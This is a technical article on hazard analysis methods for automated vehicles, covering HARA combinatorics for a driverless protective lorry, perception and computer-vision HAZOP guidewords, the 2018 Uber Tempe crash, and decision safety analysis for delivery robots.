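- the lorry's driving state (stopped, 10 km/h or 80 km/h);
- traffic in the next lane, which was always moving with no speed limit.

A database combined every scene with every malfunction in each of the four modes, giving 5,328 combinations per mode and 21,312 in total. The paper reports 145 scenes, but 5,328 divided by the 37 malfunctions is 144.

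Most of these combinations made no sense, and filters removed them automatically. Some involved a function that the lorry does not use in that mode. Others contained more than one fault or were physically impossible, such as failing to detect an object on an empty hard shoulder. The last filter removed scenes that do not belong to the mode, mainly those at 80 km/h, a speed the lorry reaches only with a human driver. Experts then judged whether each remaining event was hazardous.

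| Mode | Combinations | Relevant after filtering | Hazardous according to the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual Mode | 5,328 | 373 | 238 |
| Safe Halt | 5,328 | 344 | 105 |
| Follow Mode | 5,328 | 377 | 170 |
| Coupled Mode | 5,328 | 368 | 237 |
| Total | 21,312 | 1,462 | 750 |

The filters sorted 93% of the events, and their accuracy matters because an event removed by mistake never reaches an expert. The paper gives the number of events removed for each of four reasons, and these add up to 19,169. The database removed 19,850 events in all, which leaves at least 681 without a stated reason. The paper calls the four reasons the "major factors", so there may have been minor ones.

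*Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues, 2020) describes the 750 events as left for manual assessment. The experts had to assess 1,462 events to arrive at those 750, so this description understates their work by about half.

### "Relevant object not considered"

In one of the 170 hazardous events in Follow Mode, the function is "select relevant object" and the malfunction is "relevant object not considered". In the traffic scene, the lorry is travelling at 10 km/h with a solid line on its left and turf on its right. The weather, width and curvature are within limits, traffic is moving in the next lane, and a vulnerable object is on the hard shoulder. The experts classed the event as hazardous because the lorry would injure the person or animal if it did not stop.

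The same malfunction no longer applies if one factor changes. If there is no object on the hard shoulder, the combination is meaningless. In Safe Halt, the lorry does not perceive objects, so the function is not in use.

*Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) gives the complete HARA for the same lorry, which experts from the project carried out in group meetings. The entry closest to this event is "vehicle does not react to obstacle", in which a person is standing between the approaching lorry and a car that has made an emergency stop. The experts expected severe but not fatal injuries (S2) because the lorry is slow. They chose E2 because obstacles appear on the hard shoulder about once a week, and a car rarely stops between the two vehicles. They chose C1 because the person can step aside. The total is 5,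 so the event gets no ASIL. If the people are inside the stopped car, the bodywork protects them, so severity falls to S0 and the event again gets no ASIL.

The rating depends heavily on the person stepping aside. Someone kneeling to change a wheel might not see the lorry coming. With C3 instead of C1, the total would be 7, and detecting people on the hard shoulder would need ASIL A.

The experts rated staying on the hard shoulder more strictly than detecting people on it. If the lorry drifts slowly into the next lane, a car may hit it at high speed. They rated this S3, E4 and C1, which adds up to 8 and gives ASIL B. Stolte and colleagues acknowledge that the severity and controllability ratings came only from the experts, and that relying only on expert knowledge could lead a team to miss scenarios and build an unsafe system. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark built from industrial HARAs, notes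 that the rating step in earlier published studies still depends on expert judgement.

### How quickly the combinations grow

The number of combinations is

N = M × O × k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ

where M is the number of malfunctions, O is the number of operating modes, and each k is the number of values of one scene factor. For the lorry, this is 37 × 4 × 144 = 21,312.

Adding day or night as another factor would double the number of scenes to 288 and the total to 42,624. If the filters removed the same share as before, the experts would have to assess 2,924 events. Ten additional factors with two values each would multiply the original total by 1,024, to almost 22 million. An analysis of a lorry on a hard shoulder can omit most of these factors, but an analysis of a car in a city must include junctions, signals, cyclists, parked vehicles and much else. More functions also increase the total. A US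 study of a lane-centring system found 113 malfunctions, about three times as many as for the lorry.

Bagschik and colleagues limited the number of events partly by excluding double faults, in line with ISO 26262. The 37 malfunctions form 666 different pairs, and combining each pair with every scene and mode would give 383,616 events, 18 times as many. The exclusion is understandable, but the team also counted operation outside the design limits as a fault, so it removed any event that combined a malfunction with, for example, weather outside those limits. The team analyzed heavy fog on its own and a missed pedestrian in clear weather, but not a pedestrian missed in heavy fog, although fog is a likely reason for missing one. ISO 26262 lets analysts assume that other systems work correctly if they are sufficiently independent, but bad weather and failed detection are not independent.

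### Too much detail lowers the rating

More detailed scenes can also make the analysis less strict, because each scene is rarer. Suppose a hazardous event has severity S3 and controllability C3, and the vehicle is in the relevant situation 48 times a year. The exposure is E3, the total is 9, and the event gets ASIL C. The analysts then divide the situation by day or night, dry or wet, straight or curved, and light or heavy traffic. If the 16 resulting scenes are equally common, each occurs three times a year, which is E2. The event now gets ASIL B in each scene, although the vehicle and the road are the same.

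Bagschik and colleagues recognised this danger, so they kept their factors coarse. Analysts can also guard against it by rating the exposure of all scenes with the same hazard together, but they must then decide which scenes to group.

Dividing an event can be a legitimate way to lower a rating when the design also changes to make the vehicle safer. In the lorry's HARA, the safety goal of staying on the hard shoulder originally had ASIL D, which would have applied to the sensors, the control logic and the actuators. The experts then separated steering within the specified limits from steering beyond them. They assigned ASIL D to a new safety goal, preventing steering beyond the limits, because at full lock the lorry would swerve across the motorway too fast for other drivers to react. With steering limited, the lorry can only drift at perhaps 0.4 m/s, which gives other drivers more time,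 so the original goal needs only ASIL B.

### Fewer malfunctions or fewer scenes

Many of the 750 events led to the same hazard with the same rating. For example, the width of the hard shoulder has no effect on how well the lorry accelerates, so an analyst could treat both values of width as one for that skill. Bagschik and colleagues suggest such equivalence classes to reduce the total, but say it is difficult to prove that no hazardous event gets lost. The analyst can merge two scenes safely only if they already know that the difference between them does not matter, which is part of what the analysis is meant to find out. Width can matter for braking, though it may not seem to, because a lorry whose brakes pull to one side can end up in the next lane if the hard shoulder is narrow.

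Graubohm and colleagues reduced the number of malfunctions instead. They noticed that different faults often make a vehicle move in the same way. A car may drift into oncoming traffic because of inaccurate lane detection, poor localisation, a planning error, a wrong steering signal or a defective wheel, but the people in the oncoming car face the same danger each time. The paper therefore starts from six deviations that an observer could see from outside:

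- the vehicle does not accelerate, decelerate or change course when it should;
- it accelerates, decelerates or changes course improperly.

Each of the lorry's 37 malfunctions fits under one of these six. Combining the six, instead of the 37, with the same scenes and modes would reduce the number of combinations from 21,312 to 3,456. Analysts can also use the list to find hazardous behaviour that no single malfunction causes, which matters for the functional insufficiencies that ISO 21448 covers.

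UNICARagil, a German research project on driverless city vehicles, used this approach. In one scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction and stops at the centre line. The car should slow down, keep as far from the pedestrian as its lane allows, and pass. The analysts found that the car could endanger the pedestrian by failing to slow down, speeding up or steering towards them. It could also endanger its passengers by braking violently or steering into something at the roadside.

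The drawback is that the hazard is no longer tied to a function. If the car fails to slow down, the analysts still have to work out whether perception, planning or the brakes could be responsible, whereas the lorry's analysts knew the function from the start. The method also does not reduce the number of scenes. Graubohm and colleagues accept that even a single type of road has too many to examine by hand. They recommend a small set of reference scenarios for early design and an exhaustive set later.

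### Adding causes and probabilities

In 2020 Kramer, Neurohr and colleagues published a method that keeps the outside view but restores the link to the functions. They tried it on the Highway Chauffeur, a conceptual system for driving on German motorways at up to 130 km/h.

The analysts carry out two HAZOPs. In one, they combine basic scenarios with basic manoeuvres, such as following, changing lanes or stopping safely, and apply the keywords to each manoeuvre. The worksheet has a column for the context in which the behaviour would be correct, because hard braking, for example, is correct when there is an obstacle ahead but not on a clear road. In the other, they apply the same keywords to the inputs, computation and outputs of each functional unit and trace the effects up to the vehicle. If they find a behaviour missing from the vehicle-level table, they add a row for it.

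The 22 keywords include classic ones such as "less" and "too late", the lorry team's "physically not possible", and prompts from STPA such as "stopped too soon". Others, such as "outdated" and "misapprehended", proved useful during the work. Analysts may use "wrong" only when no other keyword fits, which keeps it from becoming a catch-all.

They then draw a fault tree that includes conditions in the surroundings as well as faults in the system. In one scenario from the Highway Chauffeur, fog impairs the laser scanner and the car enters a tunnel, where poor light impairs the cameras. A much slower car then cuts in from the left, outside the view of the front radar. The danger comes from all three sensor weaknesses together, the kind of combination that the lorry's single-fault rule would have excluded.

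The method also estimates how likely such a combination is. For each condition i, the analysts estimate e, the probability of meeting it in an hour of driving, and μ, the probability that it causes an error which spreads through the system. If they do not know μ, they set it to 1. The bound on the probability of hazard H in scenario Z is

P(H and Z) ≤ P(Z) × Σⱼ Πᵢ μᵢeᵢ

The product covers the conditions that must occur together in one sub-scenario, and the sum covers all the sub-scenarios. If fog has e = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, and a dark tunnel has e = 0.02 and μ = 0.05, a sub-scenario that requires both contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, before multiplying by P(Z).

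Adding up the sub-scenarios prevents analysts from lowering the estimated risk just by dividing a scene more finely. Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions is less safe, because the formula gives an upper bound only if the conditions do not tend to occur together. Rain and spray from other vehicles might each be present 5% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.25% for both together, but if spray occurs whenever it rains, the correct figure is 5%, 20 times as high.

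Kramer and colleagues also drop controllability from the risk rating, since passengers have very little control. This is stricter than the lorry's HARA, where a pedestrian's ability to step aside helped keep an event below ASIL A.

### Recent applications

Engineers still use the lorry's procedure. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) applies it to driverless vehicles in a depot, with four guidewords: "loss of function", "more than intended", "less than intended" and "intermittent". The analysts found eight hazards and considered two speed ranges, below 10 mph and from 10 to 25 mph, with and without restrictions on people entering the area. That makes at most 32 combinations, few enough for a team to discuss each one properly. But none of the four guidewords directly suggests late braking, and above 10 mph the stopping distance exceeds 10 m.

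*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) also assesses traffic scenarios and vehicle behaviours in pairs, but adds detail in stages. Analysts first describe scenarios in general terms, then define ranges for quantities such as speed when they need to estimate frequencies, and finally draw specific cases from those ranges for simulation. They can therefore identify hazards without first listing every specific case.

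Lindland (2025), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, takes the situations from accident records. He pairs seven failure modes, including "too late" and "too soon", with 36 patterns of events that NHTSA has identified just before crashes. This gives 252 cells for each vehicle function on each representative stretch of road, though he says that the seven failure modes rarely all apply. Analysts who use the patterns don't have to invent every situation, but the patterns describe crashes by human drivers. A radar might register a reflection from a crash barrier as an obstacle and make the car brake suddenly. The resulting rear-end collision would fit a familiar pattern, but the records would not lead an analyst to the reflection as the cause.

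## Guidewords for perception

An automated car uses a world model to choose its actions. This model is the software's current description of the road, the objects on it and the car itself. The perception system builds and continually updates the model using cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The decision software has nothing else to check the model against. If a pedestrian is missing from the model, the car can hit that pedestrian even when the decision software works as intended.

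Molloy and McDermid adapted HAZOP to look for errors in the world model. They call a serious error a "hazardous internal system state", in which the system's model of its surroundings or of itself differs significantly from reality. They say "significantly" because every world model is slightly wrong. Signals take time to reach the sensor, processing adds delay, and sensors have limited resolution. A car's model is usually adequate even if it places a lorry 20 cm from its true position. But if the model shows working brakes when the brakes have failed, the car is in a hazardous state, even if it models the road accurately.

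The method divides an autonomous system into four elements: sense, understand, decide and act. Analysts treat the first two together and look for errors at the point where "understand" passes the model to "decide". The analysis of decisions covers bad choices based on a correct model.

### Ten guidewords for a world model

Pumfrey designed SHARD for data flows, but it puts every kind of wrong data under the single guideword "value". That is enough for a simple quantity such as speed, which can only be too high, too low or missing. It is too coarse for a camera image, which may show twelve people, two lanes and a traffic light. The software may overlook one person, mistake another for a post and count a reflection as a person. Molloy and McDermid therefore went back to HAZOP's longer list and gave each guideword a meaning for perception.

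| Guideword | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No / not | A relevant object is missing from the model | Pedestrian behind another pedestrian goes undetected |
| More | The model contains too many objects | Joints in the concrete count as taxiway lines |
| Less | The model contains too few objects | Some lane markings are missing |
| As well as | The model contains an object that does not exist | A cloud appears as a lorry crossing the road |
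| Part of | Something that exists is missing from the model | Part of the carriageway does not count as drivable |
| Other than / instead | An object has the wrong class | The moon counts as an amber traffic light |
| Reverse | A quantity has the wrong sign | A pedestrian walking towards the car seems to walk away |
| Early | The system identifies an object sooner than it needs to | The car reacts unnecessarily |
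| Late | The system identifies an object too late for safe behaviour | The car has no room left to brake |
| Intermittent | An object comes and goes, or its class keeps changing | A cyclist is present in only some of the images |

Molloy and McDermid added "intermittent". An analyst could treat it as a special case of "no", but they wanted a separate prompt because perception systems often fail intermittently. They dropped "before" and "after" because they are interested in what the world model contains, not the order in which the software found it. They acknowledge that radar or lidar signals can arrive out of order after bouncing off several surfaces.

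Some of the remaining guidewords overlap. "No", "less" and "part of" all describe things that exist but are missing from the model, which engineers call false negatives. The missed pedestrians in one of the paper's photographs illustrate both "no" and "part of". Molloy and McDermid acknowledge the overlap and suggest that, with experience, analysts might reduce several guidewords to "false positive" and "false negative", perhaps keeping "more" and "less" for counting errors.

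Their own worksheet for lane centring suggests that this would lose a useful distinction. A car that recognises none of the drivable area cannot navigate, while one that recognises only part of it may choose the wrong lane or stop suddenly. A team could make the three guidewords more distinct by using "no" for a whole object that is missing, "less" for too few objects of one kind, and "part of" for an incomplete object, such as a lorry whose trailer the software has not detected.

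Many deviations are harmless. The lorry in the clouds disappears from the model as the car drives on. The pedestrian most at risk in the photograph was detected, so the car would arguably still have behaved safely. The amber moon is more dangerous because the car might slow down for it, which the driver behind would not expect. To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to know the situation and how the rest of the car responds.

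### From "less curvature" to a requirement

Safety engineers usually state requirements for the whole vehicle, such as "stay in the lane". Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point to the gap between these requirements and the safety arguments for individual perception components. A perception HAZOP can help close this gap because each row of the worksheet connects an error in the model to the vehicle's behavior.

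The analysts start with vehicle-level hazards from an earlier analysis. They then describe a scenario, including the road type, conditions and success criteria, and apply the guidewords to each piece of information the function needs. Molloy and McDermid demonstrate this on an automated lane-keeping system. The following row, slightly simplified, is from their worksheet for camera-based lane centring.

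| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Automatic lane centring |
| Parameter | Predicted lane curvature |
| Guideword | Less |
| Deviation | The predicted curvature is less than the actual curvature |
| Hazard | The car does not slow down enough for the bend and reaches its limits of sideways acceleration and steering rate |
| Situation | A road (a British main road, often with one lane each way) |
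| Consequences | The car may cross into oncoming traffic or leave the road |
| Causes | Faulty camera; misinterpreted image; value out of range; conflict between the camera and internal data |

The method also has a column for derived safety requirements, but the published tables omit it. The text discusses requirements only for a few rows on cruise control and collision warning. An analyst could complete this row by assuming some figures.

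The sideways acceleration of a car in a bend is a = v²/r, where v is its speed and r is the radius of the bend. Curvature is 1/r, so a gentle bend has low curvature. Molloy and McDermid take a limit of 3 m/s² for normal operation from UN Regulation No. 79, which covers automatic steering. Suppose the car sets its speed for a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s². For a bend with a radius of 200 m, the correct speed is √(2 × 200) = 20 m/s. If the perception system reports a radius of 450 m, the car sets its speed to √(2 × 450) = 30 m/s, and its actual sideways acceleration is 30²/200 = 4.5 m/s², well above the limit.

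The car stays within 3 m/s² only if the reported curvature is at least two-thirds of the true curvature, which for this bend means a reported radius of at most 300 m. This is a derived safety requirement for the perception system, and engineers can test it on roads of known shape. It also needs a permitted failure rate, because Molloy and McDermid consider it difficult or even impossible to prove that a learned component's outputs will always be correct. A second requirement could be that the car compares the camera's estimate with its map and uses the tighter bend if they disagree.

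The car also needs the correct value early enough. Slowing from 30 m/s to 20 m/s at 2 m/s² takes (30² − 20²)/(2 × 2) = 125 m. The guideword "late" would lead an analyst to this third requirement, but none of the lane-centring rows uses it. In the published tables, "early" and "late" appear only for the final braking command and the collision warning, not for the information they depend on.

Other rows lead to different kinds of requirement. "Reverse" applied to the distance to the vehicle ahead gives a negative distance, which would put that vehicle behind a forward-facing radar. The system should detect and reject such values. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that contributed to two deaths partly because it failed to respond to impossible data. If the system gives no collision warning at all, the requirement could be for sensors to diagnose their own failures or for the system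 to compare one sensor with another.

The tables also show how easily an analyst can get the direction of an effect wrong. The emergency-braking worksheet lists early braking as the effect of overestimating the distance to an obstacle, when the car would actually brake too late. A later table, which lists the causes of late braking, has the direction right. The same contradiction occurs in the tables for collision warning. A team could find such mistakes by tracing each row forwards to its effects and backwards to its causes.

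### "Late" and "intermittent" in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Molloy and McDermid use the crash to illustrate the guidewords "late" and "intermittent". They write that the system identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact, but according to the NTSB's accident report, it never classified her as a pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds it classified her as a bicycle and, for the first time, predicted that she would be fully in the car's path.

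| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
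| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its previous positions and from a goal typical of its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions. Herzberg was walking across the road throughout, but without those positions the software often predicted that she would stay where she was. When the classification lasted long enough for a new history to build up, it predicted that she would travel along the lane like a car or a cyclist.

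According to the NTSB, the software never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The guideword "other than" could have exposed this gap in the specification if analysts had asked why a person might appear as something else. The misclassification did not require a component to fail. The system reported no sensor or system faults during the trip, and its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

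A detection is late if the car can no longer respond in time. Uber's system limited braking to 7 m/s² and its increase to 5 m/s² per second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. From 20 m/s, close to the car's speed, stopping within these limits takes about 42 m, a distance the car would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would therefore have left enough time to stop, but 1.2 seconds before impact was too late.

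The system then lost another second because Uber was concerned about false alarms. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the danger or the operator took over. After that second, it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

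The same car had Volvo's own emergency braking, which was inactive while Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system would have detected her at 50 m, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 variations, the car would have slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it would have hit her at less than 10 mph. Starting to brake 1.4 seconds before impact would have been too late for Uber's system to stop the car, but early enough for Volvo's system to prevent most of the simulated collisions. A worksheet entry for "late" needs a figure in seconds, which the analyst can calculate only from the capabilities of the whole car.

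Analysts also need to know the design of the whole car to judge "intermittent". Switching an object's classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown was dangerous because the prediction software discarded the object's motion history at every switch. Analysts who looked only at the perception output might conclude that the switching was harmless, since the car should avoid all three. A derived safety requirement could be to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and Uber made this change after the crash. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber also told the NTSB that, by its own estimate, its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

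### What accuracy per image leaves out

Developers often measure a detector by the share of images in which it finds an object. This share is a poor measure of "intermittent" failures, which occur over a series of images. If a detector finds a pedestrian in 90% of images and its misses are independent, it has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of finding the pedestrian in five images in a row and a 41% chance of missing the pedestrian at least once.

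The effect on the car depends on how the software combines the images. If the software reacts only after five detections in a row, it needs about seven images on average. A rule that requires only three detections in five images succeeds in 99% of five-image series, because it tolerates an occasional miss. The designers could therefore meet a requirement for steady tracking without changing the detector, although a looser rule would also let through more false alarms.

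These calculations work only if one miss does not make the next more likely. Misses often have causes that last longer than one image, such as low sun, dark clothing or a dirty lens. In an extreme case, the detector might find the same 90% of pedestrians in every image and never find the other 10%. The chance of missing a pedestrian in all five images would then be one in ten, compared with one in 100,000 if misses were independent.

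In Tempe, the software switched between wrong labels, but it also held some of them for about a second. It kept the label "unknown object" from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, and "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds. At ten images a second, each period would contain about ten consecutive wrong classifications. A test that scored each image separately would count these errors but not show whether they were isolated or consecutive.

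Engineers can avoid this problem by writing the requirement for the whole encounter. For example, the system might have to track every pedestrian within 60 m with no gap longer than 0.3 seconds, in all but a stated share of encounters. They would have to test the system on continuous recordings that include the conditions most likely to cause long gaps.

### CV-HAZOP and the sources of visual errors

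Molloy and McDermid's worksheets are vague about causes. Every lane-centring row includes "Incorrect interpretation of camera data", which does not identify the conditions an engineer should test. *CV-HAZOP* (2015), an earlier adaptation of HAZOP by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, is more specific. It applies guidewords to everything that affects an image, from the light source to the software that interprets the picture.

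Their aim was to improve test data. Nobody can test a vision system on every possible image, since there are about 10^739,811 possible greyscale images of even 640 × 480 pixels. Developers therefore need to know which difficult situations to include and which images only repeat a difficulty already covered.

The team divided the path of the light into seven locations: the light source, the medium it passes through (such as air or fog), the individual object, the relations between objects, the camera's optics, its electronics and the vision algorithm. They described these locations with 52 parameters, such as the medium's transparency and the particles in it.

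The team used 17 guidewords, counting pairs such as "close/remote" as one. Seven are the classic process-plant set, five concern space and five concern time. The spatial guidewords include "where else" and "spatial periodic", which suggests a regular pattern. The team kept "before/after" because order matters inside a camera, where a flash that fires after the exposure has ended does not light the image. Molloy and McDermid later dropped this guideword.

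| Location and parameter | Guideword | What happens | Effect on the vision system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Bright areas are overexposed |
| Object, texture | No | The surface looks uniform | The system cannot match points between two images |
| Objects, positions | Spatial periodic | Similar objects stand in a regular pattern | The system confuses one object with another |
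| Objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The system takes a mirrored scene for a real one |

The 52 parameters and 17 guidewords gave 884 combinations. Some had no useful meaning and others had several, and the final list had 947 entries. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger put the effort at nine experts over a year. In *CV-HAZOP*, at least three contributors covered each location and then compared their results.

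The paper calls these entries "visual hazards", meaning anything that causes a loss of information, such as a plain white wall. They are closer to the triggering conditions of ISO 21448 than to hazards in the usual safety sense, because they become dangerous only if the vehicle relies on the missing information.

#### Testing the checklist

The team tried the list on stereo vision, in which a system estimates distance by matching points in images from two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to this task and 552 inapplicable. They could not decide on the other 106 from the existing test data. They then searched three widely used test datasets for the 289 relevant hazards.

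| Dataset | Image pairs | Visual hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (road scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

So even the road dataset contained only about a quarter of the relevant hazards. Most of the hazards the experts found involved overexposure, underexposure, lack of texture or one object hiding another. Many effects of multiple light sources, the medium and the sensor were missing from all three datasets. An algorithm could therefore score well on them without being tested on much bad weather.

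The team also checked whether the hazards made the task harder. The experts outlined the affected areas, and the team ran six stereo algorithms on the images. For every algorithm on all three datasets, the share of wrong pixels was higher inside the outlines than in the whole image, by a factor of 1.05 to 2.23. As a control, the team placed boxes of similar size at random. The error rates there were close to those for the whole image, so the higher rates were due to which areas the experts chose, not to the areas' size.

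The results for KITTI are less reliable than the others. The dataset has correct distances for only 46% of its pixels, and for 37% of those in the outlined areas, because reflections and dark surfaces also disturb the laser scanner that measured them. The test also had no group of experts working without the checklist, so it shows that the experts chose difficult areas, but not how many of these they would have missed without the guidewords.

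Zendel and others continued to develop the list. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel and colleagues, 2017) adapted the generic entries to stereo vision and tested nine algorithms on five datasets. Images with hazards again tended to be difficult, and the paper lists cases that the datasets still lacked. *Testing robustness of Computer Vision* (Murschitz, 2018) puts the number of entries at about 1,500, while *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (Zendel, 2023) puts it at over 1,000. Anyone who claims to have covered a percentage of the checklist therefore needs to say which version they used.

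Developers can create many of the missing cases with computer graphics. *UnrealStereo* (2016) does this for stereo vision, which lets researchers control the hazardous factors. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) recommends the CV-HAZOP list as a basis for judging how thorough test data is. It also warns that developers must show that artificial images are valid substitutes for real ones. Images that look realistic to a person may still differ statistically from camera images.

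The two adaptations work well together. In the curvature example, a lane-centring worksheet shows why underestimating a bend is dangerous and how much error is acceptable. An analyst could then use CV-HAZOP to find possible causes, such as worn markings, glare from a wet road or a regular row of posts that the software confuses with one another. Each cause becomes a test in which the reported curvature must stay above two-thirds of the true value.

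### Modes, shared causes and scale

The same deviation can have different effects in different operating modes. In Molloy and McDermid's example, cruise control underestimates the relative speed of the vehicle ahead, and the effect depends on whether the car is pulling away from a standstill or holding a steady speed. Their worksheet has no column for the operating mode, and they say it needs one. A derived requirement could also be to change mode, for instance to a slower form of cruise control when rain impairs the sensors. The car would first have to detect the impairment. A lidar might do this from changes in the light scattered back to it, which can indicate rain or fog.

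Failures with a shared cause are a harder problem. Molloy and McDermid analyse each type of sensor separately because cameras and radar fail in different ways, and one sensor can therefore help to meet a requirement that another cannot. They consider perception systems liable to many failures that affect several sensors at once, but leave these for further study. The Tempe car had lidar, radar and cameras, but its prediction software discarded the motion history whichever sensor had supplied it, so a fourth type of sensor would not have solved that problem.

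Extra equipment can introduce a shared cause of failure. Volvo and Uber said they did not run their systems together because the radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret each other's signals, and because the car's brake module could not resolve conflicting commands. A team that analysed the two radars separately could easily have recorded each as a safeguard for the other.

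The analysis also grows quickly. Molloy and McDermid's tables cover four functions: lane centring, cruise control, emergency braking and collision warning. They contain 94 deviations, each considered on motorways, on A roads and in towns, which makes 282 entries. Many entries repeat the one above them. Distinguishing three operating modes as well would bring the total to 846, and the four functions are only a small part of what a driverless car has to do.

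Molloy and McDermid expect manufacturers to share much of this work, as they do in civil aviation. Aircraft designers start from lists of known hazards and extend them for new designs. The Airbus A380, for example, has actively steered wheels on its landing gear, so its designers had to consider landing with the wheels out of line. Car makers could likewise start from a common analysis of lane changes or roundabouts and adapt it to their own sensors.

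Leaving out perception functions that the HARA rated QM, the category with no ASIL, would also save time, but it could miss failures that matter for safety. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues against it, using case studies in which deficiencies in QM-rated perception components had critical effects on safety. This could also happen with the unmanned lorry on the German hard shoulder, since detecting people in front of it received no ASIL.

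It is also unclear how many problems the perception guidewords find that competent engineers would otherwise miss. Molloy and McDermid anticipate the objection that the problems are obvious, and reply that such failures still reach cars on the road. This is a good reason to look for them systematically, but it does not show that these ten guidewords are the best way to do it. They developed the list from known failures, including the Tempe crash, so the fact that it can describe those failures is weak evidence that it would have predicted them. They were applying the method to a small delivery robot in a university building to get initial feedback, but they do not compare the results with those of another method or a second team.

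## Guidewords for decisions

A car can have an accurate world model and still choose a dangerous action. An analyst using guidewords to find such choices has to know what the car should have chosen. The analyst can check the world model against reality, because a pedestrian is either in the lane or not, but a decision often has no such reference. Stopping in the lane is right if a child is in front of the car, but it may be wrong if the road is clear and a lorry is close behind.

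Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022), in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*, found very little work on this problem. Research on building and verifying decision software tended to assume that someone already knew what safe behaviour was. In older systems, people made the decisions or wrote them into the software as fixed rules, and safety engineers relied on training, procedures and supervision to prevent bad decisions.

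The paper, from the University of York, proposes decision safety analysis. The analyst lists the actions the machine could take, combines each one with the relevant states of the world, and judges what would happen. They do not have to name the correct decision in advance.

### Decision safety analysis step by step

The York team tried the method on small robots that deliver packages in a three-floor university building. The robots share the corridors with people, and open doors and call the lift through the building management system. The analysts had already described the robots' surroundings and tasks. One task, "travel to destination", included exceptions such as an object in the path, a forbidden zone or a blind corner.

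The first of the five steps is to identify which features of the surroundings matter to a decision. For a driverless shuttle about to enter a British roundabout, a cyclist coming from the right matters, but a pedestrian on the footpath 20 m behind does not.

In the second step, the analysts find the decision points and list the options at each. A robot controls only its speed and direction, so the list is short. At a blind corner, it can keep its speed, slow down, take another route, or stop and wait. The analysts draw these points and options as an activity diagram, a kind of flowchart. The diagram separates decision points from "understanding points", where the robot needs a fact, such as whether a blind corner is ahead. Failing to recognise the corner is an error of understanding, whereas recognising it and continuing at full speed is a bad decision.

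In the third step, the analysts combine every option with the real state of the world and with the robot's "belief state", meaning what its world model contains. In the fourth, they judge the outcome of each combination. The following table rearranges the published results for a robot approaching a blind corner with a stationary object in its path.

| Blind corner: in reality / in the model | Same speed | Slower | Another route | Stop and wait |
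|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes / yes | Hazardous: collision | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Correct | Safe but inefficient |
| Yes / no | Hazardous | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Safe, but based on a wrong model | Safe but inefficient |
| No / yes | Safe, but shows a planning bug | Safe, but shows a planning bug | Safe, but shows a planning bug | Potentially unsafe: sudden stop |
| No / no | Correct | Safe, but shows a planning bug | Not listed | Not listed |

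The fifth step is to reduce the risk of hazardous outcomes. For a corner in the robot's model, the team required the robot to allow for it when planning a route, slow to 0.25 m/s and give audible and visible warnings. These requirements are useless for a corner missing from the model, so the team also required the building management system to enforce a lower speed there. That works only for permanent corners. A bag left beside a desk can create a temporary one, which the robot has to recognise itself, for instance by detecting that its depth camera cannot see as far as usual there.

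The analysts then look for the causes of a hazardous choice by applying a HAZOP to the understanding points that could lead to it. They leave out combinations with safe outcomes, which saves a lot of work. The team identified 32 safety requirements in this way, three of them for the building management system. As a check, the team also applied HAZOP-UML, Guiochet's HAZOP for robot design diagrams, to every point in the activity diagrams. This took 834 lines of analysis and produced no further requirements for the robots.

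The comparison is better evidence of efficiency than of completeness. Both analyses used the same activity diagrams, so both would miss a hazard absent from those diagrams, such as a wet floor. Osborne and colleagues limit their claims to one robot system in a building whose conditions people can control.

The number of combinations could become a problem in other analyses. With n yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ real states and 2ⁿ belief states, so m options give m × 4ⁿ combinations. One feature and four options give 16. If the analysts varied the corner and the object separately, as two features, there would be 64, and five features would give 4,096.

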